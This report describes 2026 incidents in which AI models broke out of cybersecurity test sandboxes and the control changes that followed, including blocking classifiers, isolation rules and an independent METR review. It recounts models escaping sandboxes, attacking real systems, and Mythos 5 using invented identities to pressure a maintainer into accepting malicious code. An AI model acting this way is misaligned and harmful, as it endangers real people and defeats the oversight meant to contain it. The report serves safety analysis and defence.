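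A second set of tests covered ordinary coding jobs that a model could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst model on these tests, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks open to cheating, and that version attacked in 38% of runs.

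Anthropic identified a decision that probably made Mythos 5's biased reasoning worse, though it found no single cause. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. Anthropic chose the other version because staff found it much more usable and it scored only slightly lower on alignment tests. It now thinks dropping the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

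### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search, in July, covered 141,006 test runs and took about a day to find three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering records for METR, and this led it to the Opus 4.6 incident, which had gone unnoticed since it happened in January.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then read. Like the cascades on live traffic, this two-stage search could miss anything that the first stage discarded.

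The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test, especially when the search's designers already knew about them. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time.

### What Anthropic changed in August

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. The company had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

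The main addition is the blocking classifier for test environments, which stops a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a modified version for training environments, designed to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. It also moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

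Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

- **Isolation:** by default, the sandbox can connect only to the model's own service, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- **Escape tests:** the model first tries to break out under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- **Solvable tasks:** testers confirm that the challenge has a solution, since agents often look elsewhere when it does not.
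- **Stated limits:** every prompt sets out which targets and actions the exercise allows.
- **Live monitoring:** a monitor that knows those limits ends any run that exceeds them.

The limits have to be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that everything it sees is simulated.

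The isolation rule can make tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and that a test without it may understate what a model could do. When a test needs a connection, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to establish whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of bounds.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and both internal and external tests were running again by 31 August. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review or a new version of the classifier at the end of August. It had already frozen changes to its training environments for a month in the spring, during which it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

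Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. That effort began in April, before anyone knew of the incidents, so it was not a response to them. By Anthropic's own account, the work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, which shows that even a large security effort can miss some systems.

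### The UK institute's incident

AISI had a separate incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it warns that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

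On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. As at OpenAI, the alert came from network monitoring, not from reading what the agent wrote. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran and is now building one.

This incident makes it harder to blame Mythos 5's behaviour mainly on a false statement about internet access, because here the access was deliberate. The agent's written reasoning was again mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it as concluding that GitHub, the site that hosted the project, was "genuinely real", but it still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. Similarly, in 24% of the harmful runs in Anthropic's replica, Mythos 5 accepted the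 systems as real but not the people.

AISI had also accidentally made the task harder in some runs, where a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding the task's limits. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, whereas Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its own four incidents.

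Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside an independent report from AISI. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considers the behaviour severe. In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) quotes the model's reply to the maintainer who challenged it: "I don't think your warning is fair". AISI no longer allows open internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

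### The independent investigation

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. METR can examine transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. AISI also planned a METR review of its own incident.

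METR has since published two other reviews of Anthropic, neither of which investigates the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal risk report from August. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers of the incident report will need the same information, because so far nearly all the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic and the partner that built the tests.
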